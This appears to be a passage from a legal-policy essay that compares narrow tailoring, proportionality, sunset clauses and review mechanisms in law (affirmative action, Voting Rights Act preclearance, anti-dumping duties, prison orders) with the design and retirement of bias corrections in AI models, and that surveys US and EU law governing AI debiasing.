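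The 51% ownership threshold created another gap. Vitolo's wife is Hispanic, but she owned only half of their restaurant. If discrimination against minority owners had made credit harder to get, a restaurant with one Hispanic owner and one white owner might have suffered too.

Gemini's pictures of Black founding fathers are an example of over-inclusion in AI. Restricting diversity prompts to requests that contain the word "person" would avoid that mistake, but it would be under-inclusive because it would miss requests for "a surgeon". Developers therefore need to count both kinds of error. Anderson cites scholars who found no clear rule in past cases about how much of either a court will tolerate.

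### Proportionality in Europe

European courts use a related test called proportionality for many restrictions on rights and freedoms. In its full form, it has three parts:

1. Suitability: the measure must be capable of advancing a legitimate aim.
2. Necessity: no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well.
3. Balance: the harm must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

A measure can fail the third part of the test, balance, even when nothing milder would work. American courts also consider harm to other people, but usually as one factor in judging whether the measure fits its purpose. European courts vary in how strictly they apply the test, and they don't always treat balance as a separate step.

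The Court of Justice of the European Union has used proportionality to judge preferences for women. In *Lommers* (2002), a Dutch ministry with few women in senior posts reserved its subsidised nursery places mainly for the children of female staff. The court accepted this as long as fathers raising children alone, who had the same childcare problem, could apply on the same terms as mothers.

In *Abrahamsson* (2000), by contrast, the court rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man, unless the gap in their qualifications was so great that the appointment would not be objective. The aim of increasing the number of female professors was legitimate, but the court considered the method disproportionate.

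### A weaker test for rules about speech

American courts also use "narrowly tailored" for a less demanding test of laws that affect speech without targeting its content. The leading case is *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). New York City required performers at an outdoor stage in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technician, so that concerts wouldn't disturb people nearby. A lower court struck the rule down because the city could have controlled the noise in less restrictive ways, such as limiting the volume.

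The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that such a rule need not be the least restrictive option. The rule must serve an important public interest that the government would achieve less effectively without it, and it must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The Court repeated this standard in 2025, when it upheld the federal law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the US market.

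Laws can still fail the weaker test. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people at least 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The state hadn't shown that it had seriously tried milder measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors.

| Test | When a milder alternative defeats the measure |
| --- | --- |
| US strict scrutiny of racial preferences | When it is workable and would serve the purpose about as well |
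| European proportionality | When it would work equally well and restrict people less |
| *Ward* test for speech | When the measure restricts substantially more speech than necessary |

The first row is an approximation. The plurality in *Paradise* said the Court had not always required the least restrictive remedy for racial discrimination, and it gave weight to the trial judge's long experience with the case. Strict scrutiny does normally require the least restrictive means for laws that target the content of speech.

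The choice of test could change a developer's decision. Suppose two diversity prompts produce equally varied pictures of surgeons, but one spoils 3 in 100 historical requests and the other spoils 2. Under the European rule, the developer should reject the first prompt because a less harmful one works equally well. Under a rule modelled on *Ward*, the developer might keep the first prompt, since one extra error in 100 is arguably not a substantial difference. A company that promises "narrow" corrections should therefore state which standard it means.

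### Criticisms of narrow tailoring

#### Unpredictable results

Anderson warns Congress that strict scrutiny has no bright-line rules. Many of the Supreme Court's decisions have no majority opinion, and most of the precedents on race come from hiring, contracting and university admissions, so measures in other fields are hard to assess. Judges also disagree about the same facts. In *H.B. Rowe*, the majority accepted the evidence about Native American firms at a confidence level of about 85%, but Niemeyer pointed out that statisticians would not normally call that result significant.

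Laws can pass this test, however. Anderson cites a study that found courts upheld about 30% of the laws they judged under strict scrutiny, including laws unrelated to race. North Carolina's experience suggests that the factors can guide a government before it reaches court. After *Croson*, the state commissioned studies, and in 2006 it replaced fixed statewide percentages with goals based on the evidence for each group. The revised law survived, although the state had applied it to three groups without enough evidence. The factors helped officials decide what to investigate more than they helped them predict how judges would weigh the results.

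#### Factors made for another purpose

The legal scholar Ian Ayres warned in a 1996 article, which Anderson cites, that it is dangerous to apply tailoring requirements developed for one compelling interest to another. Universities, for example, once justified racial preferences by the educational value of a diverse class, which called for considering each applicant's individual contribution. But considering each contractor's personal background would do little to remedy discrimination in road-building.

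Justice John Paul Stevens had a similar objection in *Paradise*. He cast the fifth vote to uphold the Alabama promotion order but thought narrow tailoring was the wrong test for a court correcting a proven violation. In his view, a department that had repeatedly broken the law should have to prove that the remedy was unreasonable. Justice Lewis Powell replied that racial distinctions are suspect whether a legislature or a court imposes them, so courts should examine both equally closely.

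Powell's reply justifies using the same level of care, but it doesn't show that every factor suits every purpose. The labour-market comparison makes sense for a model that screens job applicants, but it is much less relevant to an image generator that adds variety to suit users around the world. Developers would do better to base their criteria on the purpose of each correction than to copy the whole *Paradise* list.

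#### Holding back remedies

Narrow tailoring can also protect the discrimination that a remedy is meant to end, as Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in his dissent in *Croson*. Education Week's *Court Bars City ‘Set-Aside’ Policy Based on Race* (1989) quotes him as calling the decision "a full-scale retreat" from the Court's support for such remedies and warning that it endangered programmes in dozens of other places.

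In *The Law of Narrow Tailoring* (2021), Fiss extends the criticism to school desegregation. In 1974 the Supreme Court rejected a plan to integrate Detroit's schools with those in its mostly white suburbs. Justice Potter Stewart, who cast the deciding vote, reasoned that the violations had occurred inside Detroit, so the remedy had to stay there. Two years later, Stewart wrote the opinion allowing a remedy for housing discrimination in Chicago to extend into that city's suburbs.

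Stewart distinguished the cases by saying that the Detroit plan would have reorganised local government. Fiss finds this unconvincing, because Michigan had drawn the school districts and could redraw them. He argues that the real disagreement was about what counted as the wrong. A remedy inside the city would fit if the wrong was a set of decisions by Detroit's school board, but a wider one was needed if the wrong was the separation of Black and white children across the whole area.

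Fiss's second example is from 2007, when the Court struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that used race to decide some school transfers. He thinks the plans obviously served their goal of integration. Justice Anthony Kennedy's decisive objection was that sorting children by race offends their dignity. Fiss calls this a moral judgement presented as a technical one about means and ends.

In defence of strict review, Kennedy worried that racial classifications are divisive even when they help a disadvantaged group, and Niemeyer warned that governments might continue them whether or not discrimination persists. Fiss himself accepts narrow tailoring in some cases. If police hunting two Black suspects searched homes throughout a Black neighbourhood, he would want a court to ask whether they could have traced the car or checked security cameras instead.

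His argument is therefore strongest against using narrow tailoring to avoid deciding what the problem is. A developer could make the same mistake. A correction that affects pictures of nurses looks too broad if the stated problem is that a model draws only male surgeons, but it may be appropriately broad if the problem is that the model stereotypes hospital staff.

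## Time limits and sunset review in law

Even a closely fitted measure can outlast the problem it was meant to solve, so American courts also consider a racial preference's duration, one of the *Paradise* factors. The Supreme Court has said that a preference should end once the effects of the discrimination it addresses are gone, as Anderson notes in her guide for Congress. North Carolina's road-building programme had an expiry date and the state studied the evidence again every five years, which counted in the programme's favour. The Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's preference for minority contractors partly because it had run for 20 years with no end date.

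The time limits described here apply to governments, trade authorities and courts. None of them requires an AI developer to retire a correction, although a developer could copy them.

### Four ways to end a measure

The simplest limit is a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing any voting rule. According to the Supreme Court's *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013), Congress set the requirement to expire after five years.

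A measure can also end when it has achieved its purpose. The UN convention on discrimination against women, adopted in 1979, lets countries use "temporary special measures", such as quotas for female candidates, to speed up equality in practice. Under Article 4(1), these measures do not count as discrimination, but they must not lead to permanently separate standards for men and women. Countries must end them when "the objectives of equality of opportunity and treatment have been achieved".

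The UN committee that monitors the convention explained this rule in its General Recommendation No. 25 (2004). It said that a measure should last until its results have been achieved and have held for some time, not for a number of years chosen in advance. A temporary measure can therefore last for decades.

Article 4(2) treats the protection of maternity separately and sets no end point for it, since pregnancy will continue after equality is achieved. An AI developer could make the same distinction. An instruction that offsets a model's stereotypes may become unnecessary, but one that tells the model about a lasting difference in the law should stay for as long as the law does.

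Scheduled reviews are a third option. Anti-dumping duties are extra taxes on imports that foreign companies sell too cheaply. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, these duties end after five years unless a review finds that they are still needed. Finally, the law can give the people bound by a measure the right to demand that it end. The US Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 gives prison authorities this right two years after a court orders them to improve conditions.

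| Way of ending | Example | What happens if nobody acts | What it takes to keep the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | Preclearance of voting rules | It ends | A new vote in Congress |
| Condition met | Special measures for women | It continues | Equality not yet achieved |
| Scheduled review | Anti-dumping duties | It ends after five years | A finding that dumping and injury would probably continue or return |
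| Right to demand termination | Court orders about prisons | It continues until someone asks | A written finding that the order is still needed to correct a current violation |

The third column matters most for measures that people have forgotten. A forgotten duty expires after five years, while a quota can continue indefinitely because nobody has to check whether it has achieved its purpose.

### The 25-year expectation in university admissions

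In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court let the University of Michigan Law School consider race as one of many factors in choosing a diverse class. The Court added that such policies "must be limited in time" and that every governmental use of race needs "a logical end point". Anderson (2024), in *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education*, explains that a university could meet this requirement with a sunset clause or with periodic reviews of whether racial preferences were still necessary.

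The law school had not promised to end its racial preferences by a set date or on reaching a set target. The Supreme Court accepted its word that it would stop as soon as practicable, and added that it expected racial preferences to be no longer necessary in 25 years. The Court briefly explained that 25 years had passed since Justice Powell first approved the use of race for student diversity, and that the number of minority applicants with high grades and test scores had grown in that time.

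The justices disagreed about whether the 25 years were a deadline or a forecast. Anderson's guide for Congress collects their separate opinions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought one could hope for such progress but "not firmly forecast" it. Justice Clarence Thomas treated the sentence as a ruling that the preferences would be illegal in 25 years, and added that they were illegal already. *The last twenty five years of affirmative action*, a law journal article, defends time limits because they force a periodic review, but criticizes the number 25 as one that "came out of the blue".

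#### What the Court demanded in 2023

Twenty years later, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Court struck down the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard* (2023) gives three main reasons. The programmes had no measurable objectives, they disadvantaged and stereotyped some students by race, and they had no end date or other stopping point.

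The first and third reasons are closely connected. The universities said they wanted to train future leaders, expose students to diverse viewpoints and help people of different races understand each other. The majority called these goals worthy but too vague for a court to measure, so no court could tell when a university had achieved them and should stop. By contrast, it said, a court can judge whether remedies for school segregation have removed the effects of the old system.

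Both universities admitted they had no timeline for ending their use of race, and neither named a demographic benchmark that would make it unnecessary. At the hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts told North Carolina's lawyer, "I don't see how you can say that the program will ever end."

The universities pointed out that they reviewed their programmes regularly, which *Grutter* had seemed to allow. Roberts answered in his majority opinion that periodic review could not make an unconstitutional programme constitutional, and that *Grutter* had required the programmes to end regardless of the reviews' results. On this view, holding reviews is not enough if no result would lead a university to end its programme.

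A target share of minority students would have given the universities' programmes a clear end point, but it would have made them illegal for another reason. The majority also criticised the steady share of minority students the universities admitted each year as a sign of "racial balancing", or aiming for a set racial mix. Alabama's police order in *Paradise* could use a 25% goal because it corrected proven discrimination in a particular labour market.

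The constitutional rule against racial balancing does not apply to a private company's image generator, so its developer may be able to define success as a specific share, such as the percentage of surgeons in its pictures who are women. Other laws apply to hiring tools and are covered later.

#### The dissents

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, called the 25-year figure arbitrary because it only matched the time between two earlier cases. She rejected "the fantasy that racial inequality will end at a predictable hour" and thought the end point should depend on social conditions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that ignoring race too early would widen existing gaps and so delay the day when race no longer affects people's opportunities.

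Sotomayor's objection to a fixed end date is convincing, because the passing of 25 years is not evidence that a problem has been solved. But it answers only part of the majority's complaint. A university that rejects a fixed date still needs to say what evidence would persuade it to stop, and Harvard and North Carolina had not done so.

The Court did not formally overrule *Grutter*, though Thomas thought it was overruled "for all intents and purposes". Anderson suggests that the majority may have concluded that *Grutter* had expired on its own terms, although five of the 25 years remained. Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended the timing in a separate opinion, noting that the first students affected would graduate in 2028.

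### Five-year reviews of anti-dumping duties

Trade law limits anti-dumping duties by both a date and a condition. Dumping usually means selling a product abroad for less than it costs in the exporter's home market. If a steelmaker charges $100 a tonne at home and $80 abroad, an importing country whose steelmakers suffer as a result may add a duty of up to $20. Article 11.1 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement allows the duty to remain only as long as, and to the extent, necessary to counteract the harmful dumping.

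Under Article 11.3, an anti-dumping duty must end within five years unless the authorities begin a review before then and determine that its expiry "would be likely to lead to continuation or recurrence of dumping and injury". They can start the review themselves or when the domestic industry requests one and provides supporting evidence. The duty may stay in place during the review. Each renewal lasts another five years, and the agreement does not limit the number of renewals.

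To extend an anti-dumping duty, the authorities must find that both dumping and injury would probably continue or return without it. The exporter does not have to prove that the duty is unnecessary. In a 2003 dispute over Japanese steel, the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, held that a merely possible or plausible return of dumping is not enough.

In the United States, two agencies share the decision. The Department of Commerce forecasts whether dumping would continue or return, and the International Trade Commission forecasts whether it would harm American producers. Commerce begins every review automatically but must revoke the duty within 90 days if no American producer responds.

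#### Evidence gathered while the duty is in force

Each agency has to predict what would happen without a duty while the duty is still affecting the market. In a policy bulletin published in 1998, Commerce said it would normally expect dumping to continue or return in any of three situations:

1. The exporters kept dumping despite the duty.
2. They stopped exporting the product.
3. They stopped dumping, but their exports fell significantly.

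Almost any response to the duty therefore counts as a reason to keep it. The main exception is when exporters stop dumping and still sell about as much as before. This exception is reasonable, because companies that can compete at fair prices have less reason to dump. But exports can also fall because a customer found another supplier or a factory closed, and that would still count against the exporter.

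When Argentina challenged American practice at the WTO in 2003, it presented figures showing that Commerce had predicted dumping in every review in which the domestic industry took part. The Trade Commission is the more serious obstacle to renewal. Starting in 1998, the two agencies reviewed about 300 older duties, and roughly half of them ended, many because no American producer defended them. In later rounds the United States has continued most of the duties it reviewed. A 1978 duty on Japanese steel strand used to strengthen concrete was still in force after five reviews.

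The automatic deadline therefore worked well for removing duties nobody wanted, but was much less effective when an industry defended a duty. The later figures also make the reviews look weaker than they are, because the first round had already removed many of the least useful duties.

### Court orders about prisons

In the 1990s, many American prisons and jails operated under long-standing court orders about overcrowding, medical care and other conditions. Congress thought judges were managing prisons too closely and for too long, so it passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act in 1996 to limit such orders.

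The act limits the scope of an order as well as its duration. Before a judge orders a prison to change its future conduct, the judge must find that the order:

- is "narrowly drawn";
- "extends no further than necessary" to correct the violation of a federal right; and
- is "the least intrusive means necessary" to correct it.

The judge must also give substantial weight to any harm to public safety. These conditions resemble strict scrutiny, but they apply to remedies for any violation of prisoners' federal rights, whether or not race is involved.

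Two years after the order, either side can ask the court to end it. If the court refuses, they can ask again a year later. Each time, the order ends unless the judge finds in writing that it remains necessary to correct a "current and ongoing violation" and still meets the three conditions on scope. A prison can also demand immediate termination if the judge issued the order without finding that it met those three conditions.

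A judge could defeat this right by delaying a decision. Congress therefore provided that an order is automatically suspended 30 days after a request to end it, and remains so until the judge rules. The court can extend the 30 days to as many as 90 if it finds good reason. The Supreme Court upheld the automatic suspension in *Miller v. French* (2000).

The strict wording still allows large remedies. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring California to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of the number its prisons were designed to hold. Overcrowding had left medical and mental health care so poor that prisoners were dying needlessly, and years of milder orders had failed. The reduction affected many prisoners who were not ill, but the majority accepted this because nothing narrower would have corrected the violation.

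The phrase "current and ongoing" causes more difficulty, since a successful order may leave no current violation to find. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced this problem in a 2003 case about a legal clinic run by prisoners at Graterford prison in Pennsylvania. An earlier order had stopped the prison from closing the clinic. The prisoners argued that closing it would deprive them of access to the courts, but the judges allowed the order to end because a possible future violation was not a current one. Under this reading, prisoners may have to suffer the harm before they can get the protection back.

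### When success hides the need

The same difficulty led to the most famous American argument about when to end a remedy. The Voting Rights Act applied preclearance to places that had used a literacy test or similar device for voters and had voter registration or turnout below 50% in the 1964 presidential election. Congress renewed the arrangement four times:

| Year | Length of the new term | Change to the formula for choosing places |
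| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | 5 years | Original, based on 1964 |
| 1970 | 5 years | Added places that met the test in 1968 |
| 1975 | 7 years | Added places that met the test in 1972, and counted English-only voting materials in some areas as a device |
| 1982 | 25 years | None |
| 2006 | 25 years | None |

A place could also leave the scheme early, through a process called bailout. From 1982, the requirements included ten years without using a forbidden test, being refused preclearance, or losing a discrimination case under another part of the act. Shelby County, Alabama, did not apply, because the Justice Department had recently objected to voting changes from within the county. The county sued to end the scheme instead.

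#### The demand for current evidence

In 2013 the Court struck down the formula by five votes to four. Roberts wrote for the majority that a law imposing "current burdens" must be justified by "current needs", and that the formula relied on old data about practices that had been banned for over 40 years.

Chief Justice Roberts had strong evidence that conditions had changed. In 1965, the white voter registration rate in Mississippi was 63.2 percentage points higher than the Black rate. By 2004, the Black rate was 3.8 points higher. Federal officials objected to 14.2% of proposed voting changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to only 0.16% in the decade before the Voting Rights Act's 2006 renewal.

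The act's defenders replied that preclearance itself had caused much of the improvement by deterring discrimination, and that discrimination would return without it. Roberts agreed that the act deserved much of the credit, but he did not accept deterrence as a sufficient reason to continue preclearance. He wrote that this theory would make it "effectively immune from scrutiny". Either a bad record or a clean one could be used to justify keeping it.

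He also argued that if Congress had started from scratch in 2006, it could not rationally have chosen this formula. An AI developer deciding whether to renew an old correction can likewise ask whether anyone would add it to the current model.

#### The umbrella reply

In her dissent, Ginsburg compared ending preclearance to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". In a longer passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, she pointed out that preclearance was one of the current conditions the majority claimed to be examining. Low discrimination under preclearance therefore could not show what would happen without it.

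Ginsburg was right about what the improved registration figures could prove. Roberts was also right that the deterrence argument alone could be used to justify keeping any remedy forever. Settling the matter requires evidence that remains visible while the remedy is in force, and both sides offered some.

One source of evidence was the record of attempts that preclearance had stopped. Reed College's *Ginsburg, Dissenting*, a summary of her opinion, reports that the Justice Department dealt with more than 1,500 discriminatory practices in the covered places over 22 years. These attempts are evidence that the threat preclearance guarded against had continued. The falling objection rate suggests the opposite, although it could also mean that officials had learned which proposals would fail and stopped making them.

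The other source was a comparison with places outside the scheme. A lower court had counted successful discrimination cases under the part of the act that applied nationwide. If the covered places lost more cases even though their new rules were checked in advance, the underlying problem was probably worse there. The lower court upheld the formula on this basis but called the question close. A dissenting judge broke the figures down by state and found that the five worst states outside the scheme had worse records than eight of the covered ones.

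That breakdown weakened the case for the formula more than the case for preclearance. The national comparison suggested that discrimination was still concentrated in the covered places as a group, but it couldn't justify covering Arizona or Alaska, where no reported case against the state had succeeded in 24 years. The majority likewise struck down only the formula and left Congress free to write a new one. Ginsburg objected that preclearance could not operate without a formula, and Congress has not passed a new one.

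The ruling in effect tested what happens when the remedy is removed, but the results are disputed. The political scientists Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White found no clear fall in minority registration or turnout in the first elections afterwards. A 2024 study by the Brennan Center for Justice, which supports restoring preclearance, covered a longer period and found that the turnout gap between white and non-white voters had grown almost twice as fast in formerly covered counties as in similar counties elsewhere. The two results are compatible if the harm built up slowly or if campaigners initially mobilised more voters in response. In either case, a short trial without a correction can miss the harm.

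### The Voting Rights Act decision of April 2026

The Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) concerned Section 2 of the act, which applies nationwide and has no expiry date. Courts had read Section 2 as sometimes requiring states to draw districts in which a minority group is the majority. Louisiana added a second mostly Black district after a federal judge found that its earlier map probably violated this rule. The justices held, six to three, that Section 2 had not required the new district and that drawing it on the basis of race was unconstitutional.

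Fox News reports that at the October 2025 hearing, Kavanaugh and other conservative justices seemed open to the idea that Congress had intended a kind of "sunset period" for Section 2. The decision set no end date, but Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion treated duration as an open question. It noted that a 2023 case had not decided whether race-based redistricting under Section 2 could "extend indefinitely into the future" as conditions changed.

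Alito answered by changing what a challenger must prove. Courts must now focus on present-day intentional discrimination and give much less weight to older discrimination and its lingering effects. If progress makes evidence of intentional discrimination today hard to find, he wrote, "that is cause for celebration". Section 2 remains in force but now applies to far fewer maps.

Justice Elena Kagan repeated the umbrella argument in dissent and added another. Under the old test, challengers had to show that minority voters lived close enough together to form a district and that racial groups voted for different candidates. Kagan called these requirements "built-in sunset clauses" because successful claims become impossible as neighbourhoods mix and voting patterns converge. She noted that the number of successful claims had already fallen in every decade since 1982.

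Such conditions partly avoid the umbrella problem. Preclearance could directly reduce the discrimination used to judge whether it was still needed, but drawing a mostly Black district doesn't make people move or vote alike. If segregation and racially divided voting decline anyway, that is a fairly trustworthy sign that the remedy can stop. AI developers can look for a similar sign by measuring what a model does with the correction switched off.

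But the majority raised the serious objection that where most Black voters support one party and most white voters the other, the two groups will choose different candidates even if nobody votes on the basis of race. The old requirements could then remain satisfied for reasons unrelated to discrimination, which would make them unreliable as a stopping condition.

As a result, within about two weeks some state legislatures had passed or were considering maps that eliminated majority-minority districts before the 2026 elections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026).

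### Whether sunset reviews end anything

Texas has one of the longest records of regular sunset reviews. A 1977 law abolishes most state agencies on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue them, usually for another 12 years. Before each vote, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public examines whether the agency is still needed and how it could work better.

The commission's own figures suggest that about four in five reviews end with the agency continuing. Since 1977, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more. Many of the abolished agencies were small, and it is hard to know how many the legislature would have abolished without the reviews.

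The legislature has adopted most of the commission's recommendations, so agencies that survive sunset review often have different powers or procedures afterward. Counting only abolitions would therefore underestimate the effect of review. Similarly, a review of a correction to an AI model could keep an instruction but narrow the requests it applies to.

Automatic expiry also gives power to anyone who can block a renewal. In 2017 the Texas legislature failed to pass a bill continuing the state's medical board, which licenses doctors, although nobody had concluded that the state no longer needed it. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used the bill as leverage for unrelated measures on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board from expiring.

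Reviews also take a lot of work. Around three dozen American states passed sunset laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but about a third later repealed or suspended theirs, often because the reviews took a lot of legislators' time and ended few agencies.

Preclearance had the opposite weakness to the Texas reviews. Congress compiled thousands of pages of evidence before the 2006 renewal, but renewed the scheme without using any of it to revise the formula that determined which states were covered. Its members may have feared that reopening the formula would break up the coalition behind the law. Roberts's main reason for striking the formula down seven years later was that Congress had left it unchanged.

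## Laws that already apply to the debiasing of AI

Few of the limits described so far bind AI developers directly. Developers do face other laws, and which ones apply depends mainly on the decisions people use the model to make.

### Public and private duties

The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause restrains governments, so a city that ranks job applicants with an AI model must obey it. If the city corrects the model by classifying applicants by race, a court will apply strict scrutiny. A private company that ranks applicants must follow statutes instead. The main one for employment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII protects white people and men too, so an employer whose model favours Black or female applicants, as many models did in the hiring experiments described earlier, may be breaking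 the law.

Title VII forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race or another protected trait. It also forbids disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes one group without a good enough business reason. The distinction matters for AI because a model can produce racial gaps that nobody intended. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) describe a lender whose model never receives applicants' race but learns that customers of certain shops and banks default more often, partly because segregation and unequal wealth affect where people shop and bank. They consider disparate impact the main legal route for challenging such a gap.

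| Use of the model | Main US law on discrimination |
| --- | --- |
| A city ranks job applicants | Equal Protection Clause and Title VII |
| A private company ranks job applicants | Title VII |
| A bank decides on loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| A landlord screens tenants | Fair Housing Act |
| A private university that takes federal money selects students | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act |
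| An image generator draws a surgeon for a user | Usually none of these |

The last row differs because a picture of a surgeon doesn't deny anyone a job or a loan. But if an employer uses a chatbot to score résumés, Title VII applies to the employer and perhaps to the company that supplied the software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that a supplier of screening software can act as an employer's agent.

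The constitutional test can apply to private institutions too. The Supreme Court used it to judge admissions at Harvard, a private university, because Harvard takes federal money.

### Whether debiasing is itself discrimination

If an employer corrects a model that rejects too many Black applicants, a white applicant whom the corrected model rejects might sue for disparate treatment. The closest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white, as were seven of the nine eligible for captain. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable.

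#### Debiasing as affirmative action

Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, applies *Ricci* to an employer that adds a fairness constraint, an instruction limiting how far a model's results may differ between groups. He expects courts to treat the constraint as a race-based action, however good the employer's motives. A rejected applicant could ask programmers to remove the constraint and rerun the model. If the model then selected her, she would have unusually strong evidence that she was rejected because of her race.

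The employer would need a legal justification, and the one in *Ricci*, a strong basis for fearing disparate impact liability, is hard to establish. A model built to identify good employees is arguably job-related by design, which gives the employer a defence against a disparate impact claim. An employer with a good defence has little basis for fearing liability, so it can't use *Ricci* to justify the correction.

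Bent finds a voluntary affirmative action plan more promising. The Supreme Court allowed such plans in 1979 and 1987 under three conditions:

1. The plan addresses a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated type of job.
2. It does not unnecessarily harm other workers' interests or completely bar their advancement.
3. It is temporary, if it reserves a specific number of positions.

An employer with a balanced workforce and a biased new model would have trouble meeting the first condition. Bent would extend the condition to cases where tests before launch show that the uncorrected model would probably produce a gap large enough to support a lawsuit.

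Bent thinks the third condition, which resembles a sunset requirement, would apply only to strict constraints, such as one demanding equal selection rates. He also quotes federal guidelines that say the race-conscious parts of a plan should last "only so long as is necessary". Of the American rules discussed here, these guidelines come closest to requiring a private employer to end a correction. However, Bent was writing in 2020, and agencies can withdraw guidelines.

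*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) starts from a similar point but bases its analysis on the Constitution, so it mainly concerns governments. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. Ho and Xiang argue that most debiasing methods amount to a similar adjustment, and that courts will probably treat them as affirmative action.

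They look for justification in government contracting cases, such as *Croson*, which let a government use explicit racial numbers if it has strong evidence of discrimination it played a part in. The correction should then match the size of that discrimination. In their example, a university discovers that its preference for alumni's children disadvantages minority applicants by an average of 20 points, which might justify adding 20 points to those applicants' scores.

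This approach would give developers a principled way to decide how strong a correction should be, but it would leave many biases uncorrected. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that an agency could train a hiring model on a technology company's data, so that the model inherits the company's bias, and be unable to show that the agency was responsible for it. The problem would be worse for a language model, because its stereotypes come from text by millions of people who have no connection with the agency.

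Ho and Xiang also show why hiding race from a model can make it less fair and less accurate. Suppose minority students take fewer optional computer science courses because they feel unwelcome in them. The number of courses taken then predicts job performance well for the majority but hardly at all for the minority. A model that is given each applicant's race can put less weight on the courses for minority applicants, while a model without that information will reject good minority candidates.

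The model that uses race could therefore fare better under narrow tailoring, but the Court's hostility to racial classification counts against it. Employers also face a 1991 federal ban on adjusting scores or setting different cutoffs by race on "employment related tests". Bent argues that the ban covers aptitude tests but not models that weigh many facts about a candidate. No court had settled that question when he wrote.

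#### Debiasing as the removal of an unfair obstacle

Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that courts should ask whether a particular debiasing step discriminates against anyone before they apply the demanding rules on affirmative action. On this view, if the step doesn't discriminate, those rules don't apply and the developer needs no special justification.

Kim points out that the law has never banned all awareness of race. Employers may collect demographic data and try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. She considers some debiasing similarly permissible, such as fixing unrepresentative training data or reconsidering what a model should predict. She accepts that other methods are probably illegal, and finds it unclear whether a model may use a person's race when making a prediction about them.

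The two sides differ most over what to compare a corrected model with. Bent's hypothetical applicant compares it with the same model without the fairness constraint. Kim argues that no single correct model exists to serve as that baseline, because building a model involves many choices and two equally accurate models can disagree about the same applicant. On this view, an applicant who would have done better under one of those models was never entitled to have it used.

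Her argument is strongest for choices made while building a model, such as adding more dark-skinned faces to a facial recognition system's training data. It is weaker for a correction added to a finished model, because a court can run the model without it. This gives developers an incentive to avoid corrections that are easy to retire, such as a line in a system prompt, because they are also easy to switch off in a lawsuit to show who lost out.

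The activation edit that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring models falls between the two. It moves every applicant to the same neutral point, which looks more like removing a bias than granting a preference. But the researchers had to use information about race to find the direction they edited, and a court might object to that.

#### The dispute in 2026

Recent events have made Kim's position harder to rely on. Banks and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court's April 2026 decision on voting districts, *Louisiana v. Callais*, brings the Court closer to forbidding any attention to racial outcomes. Five weeks later, a majority of the Court referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time, in an unsigned order.

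In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that federal guidance on disparate impact under Title VII was unconstitutional because it pressed employers to make race-based decisions. It also concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. These opinions do not bind courts, and Title VII still forbids disparate impact.

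Banks and colleagues imagine an employer whose screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black ones. The employer retrains the model on reweighted data to narrow the gap. Kim might well call this a repair to the data, but Banks and colleagues warn that a court following *Ricci* could call it discrimination. *Callais* suggests that only a response to intentional discrimination would justify considering race, and AI bias is usually unintentional. Leaving a biased model alone might therefore be legally safer for an employer than fixing it, an outcome Banks and colleagues oppose.

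Their forecast may be too gloomy. *Callais* left the employment and housing statutes in place. The New Haven firefighters in *Ricci* had studied for months for an exam whose rules the city had announced, while job applicants have no such stake in a model still in development. The Court said in that case that employers may consider how to make a test fair to every race before they give it. Correcting a model before launch is therefore probably safer than correcting it after seeing which real applicants it selected.

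### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

A developer who wants to check a model for racial bias often needs to know people's race. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations from using such sensitive data, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides an exception for correcting bias.

The exception used to be in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many hiring tools. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines that paragraph in detail. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) deleted it and put a wider permission in a new Article 4a. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026 (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*).

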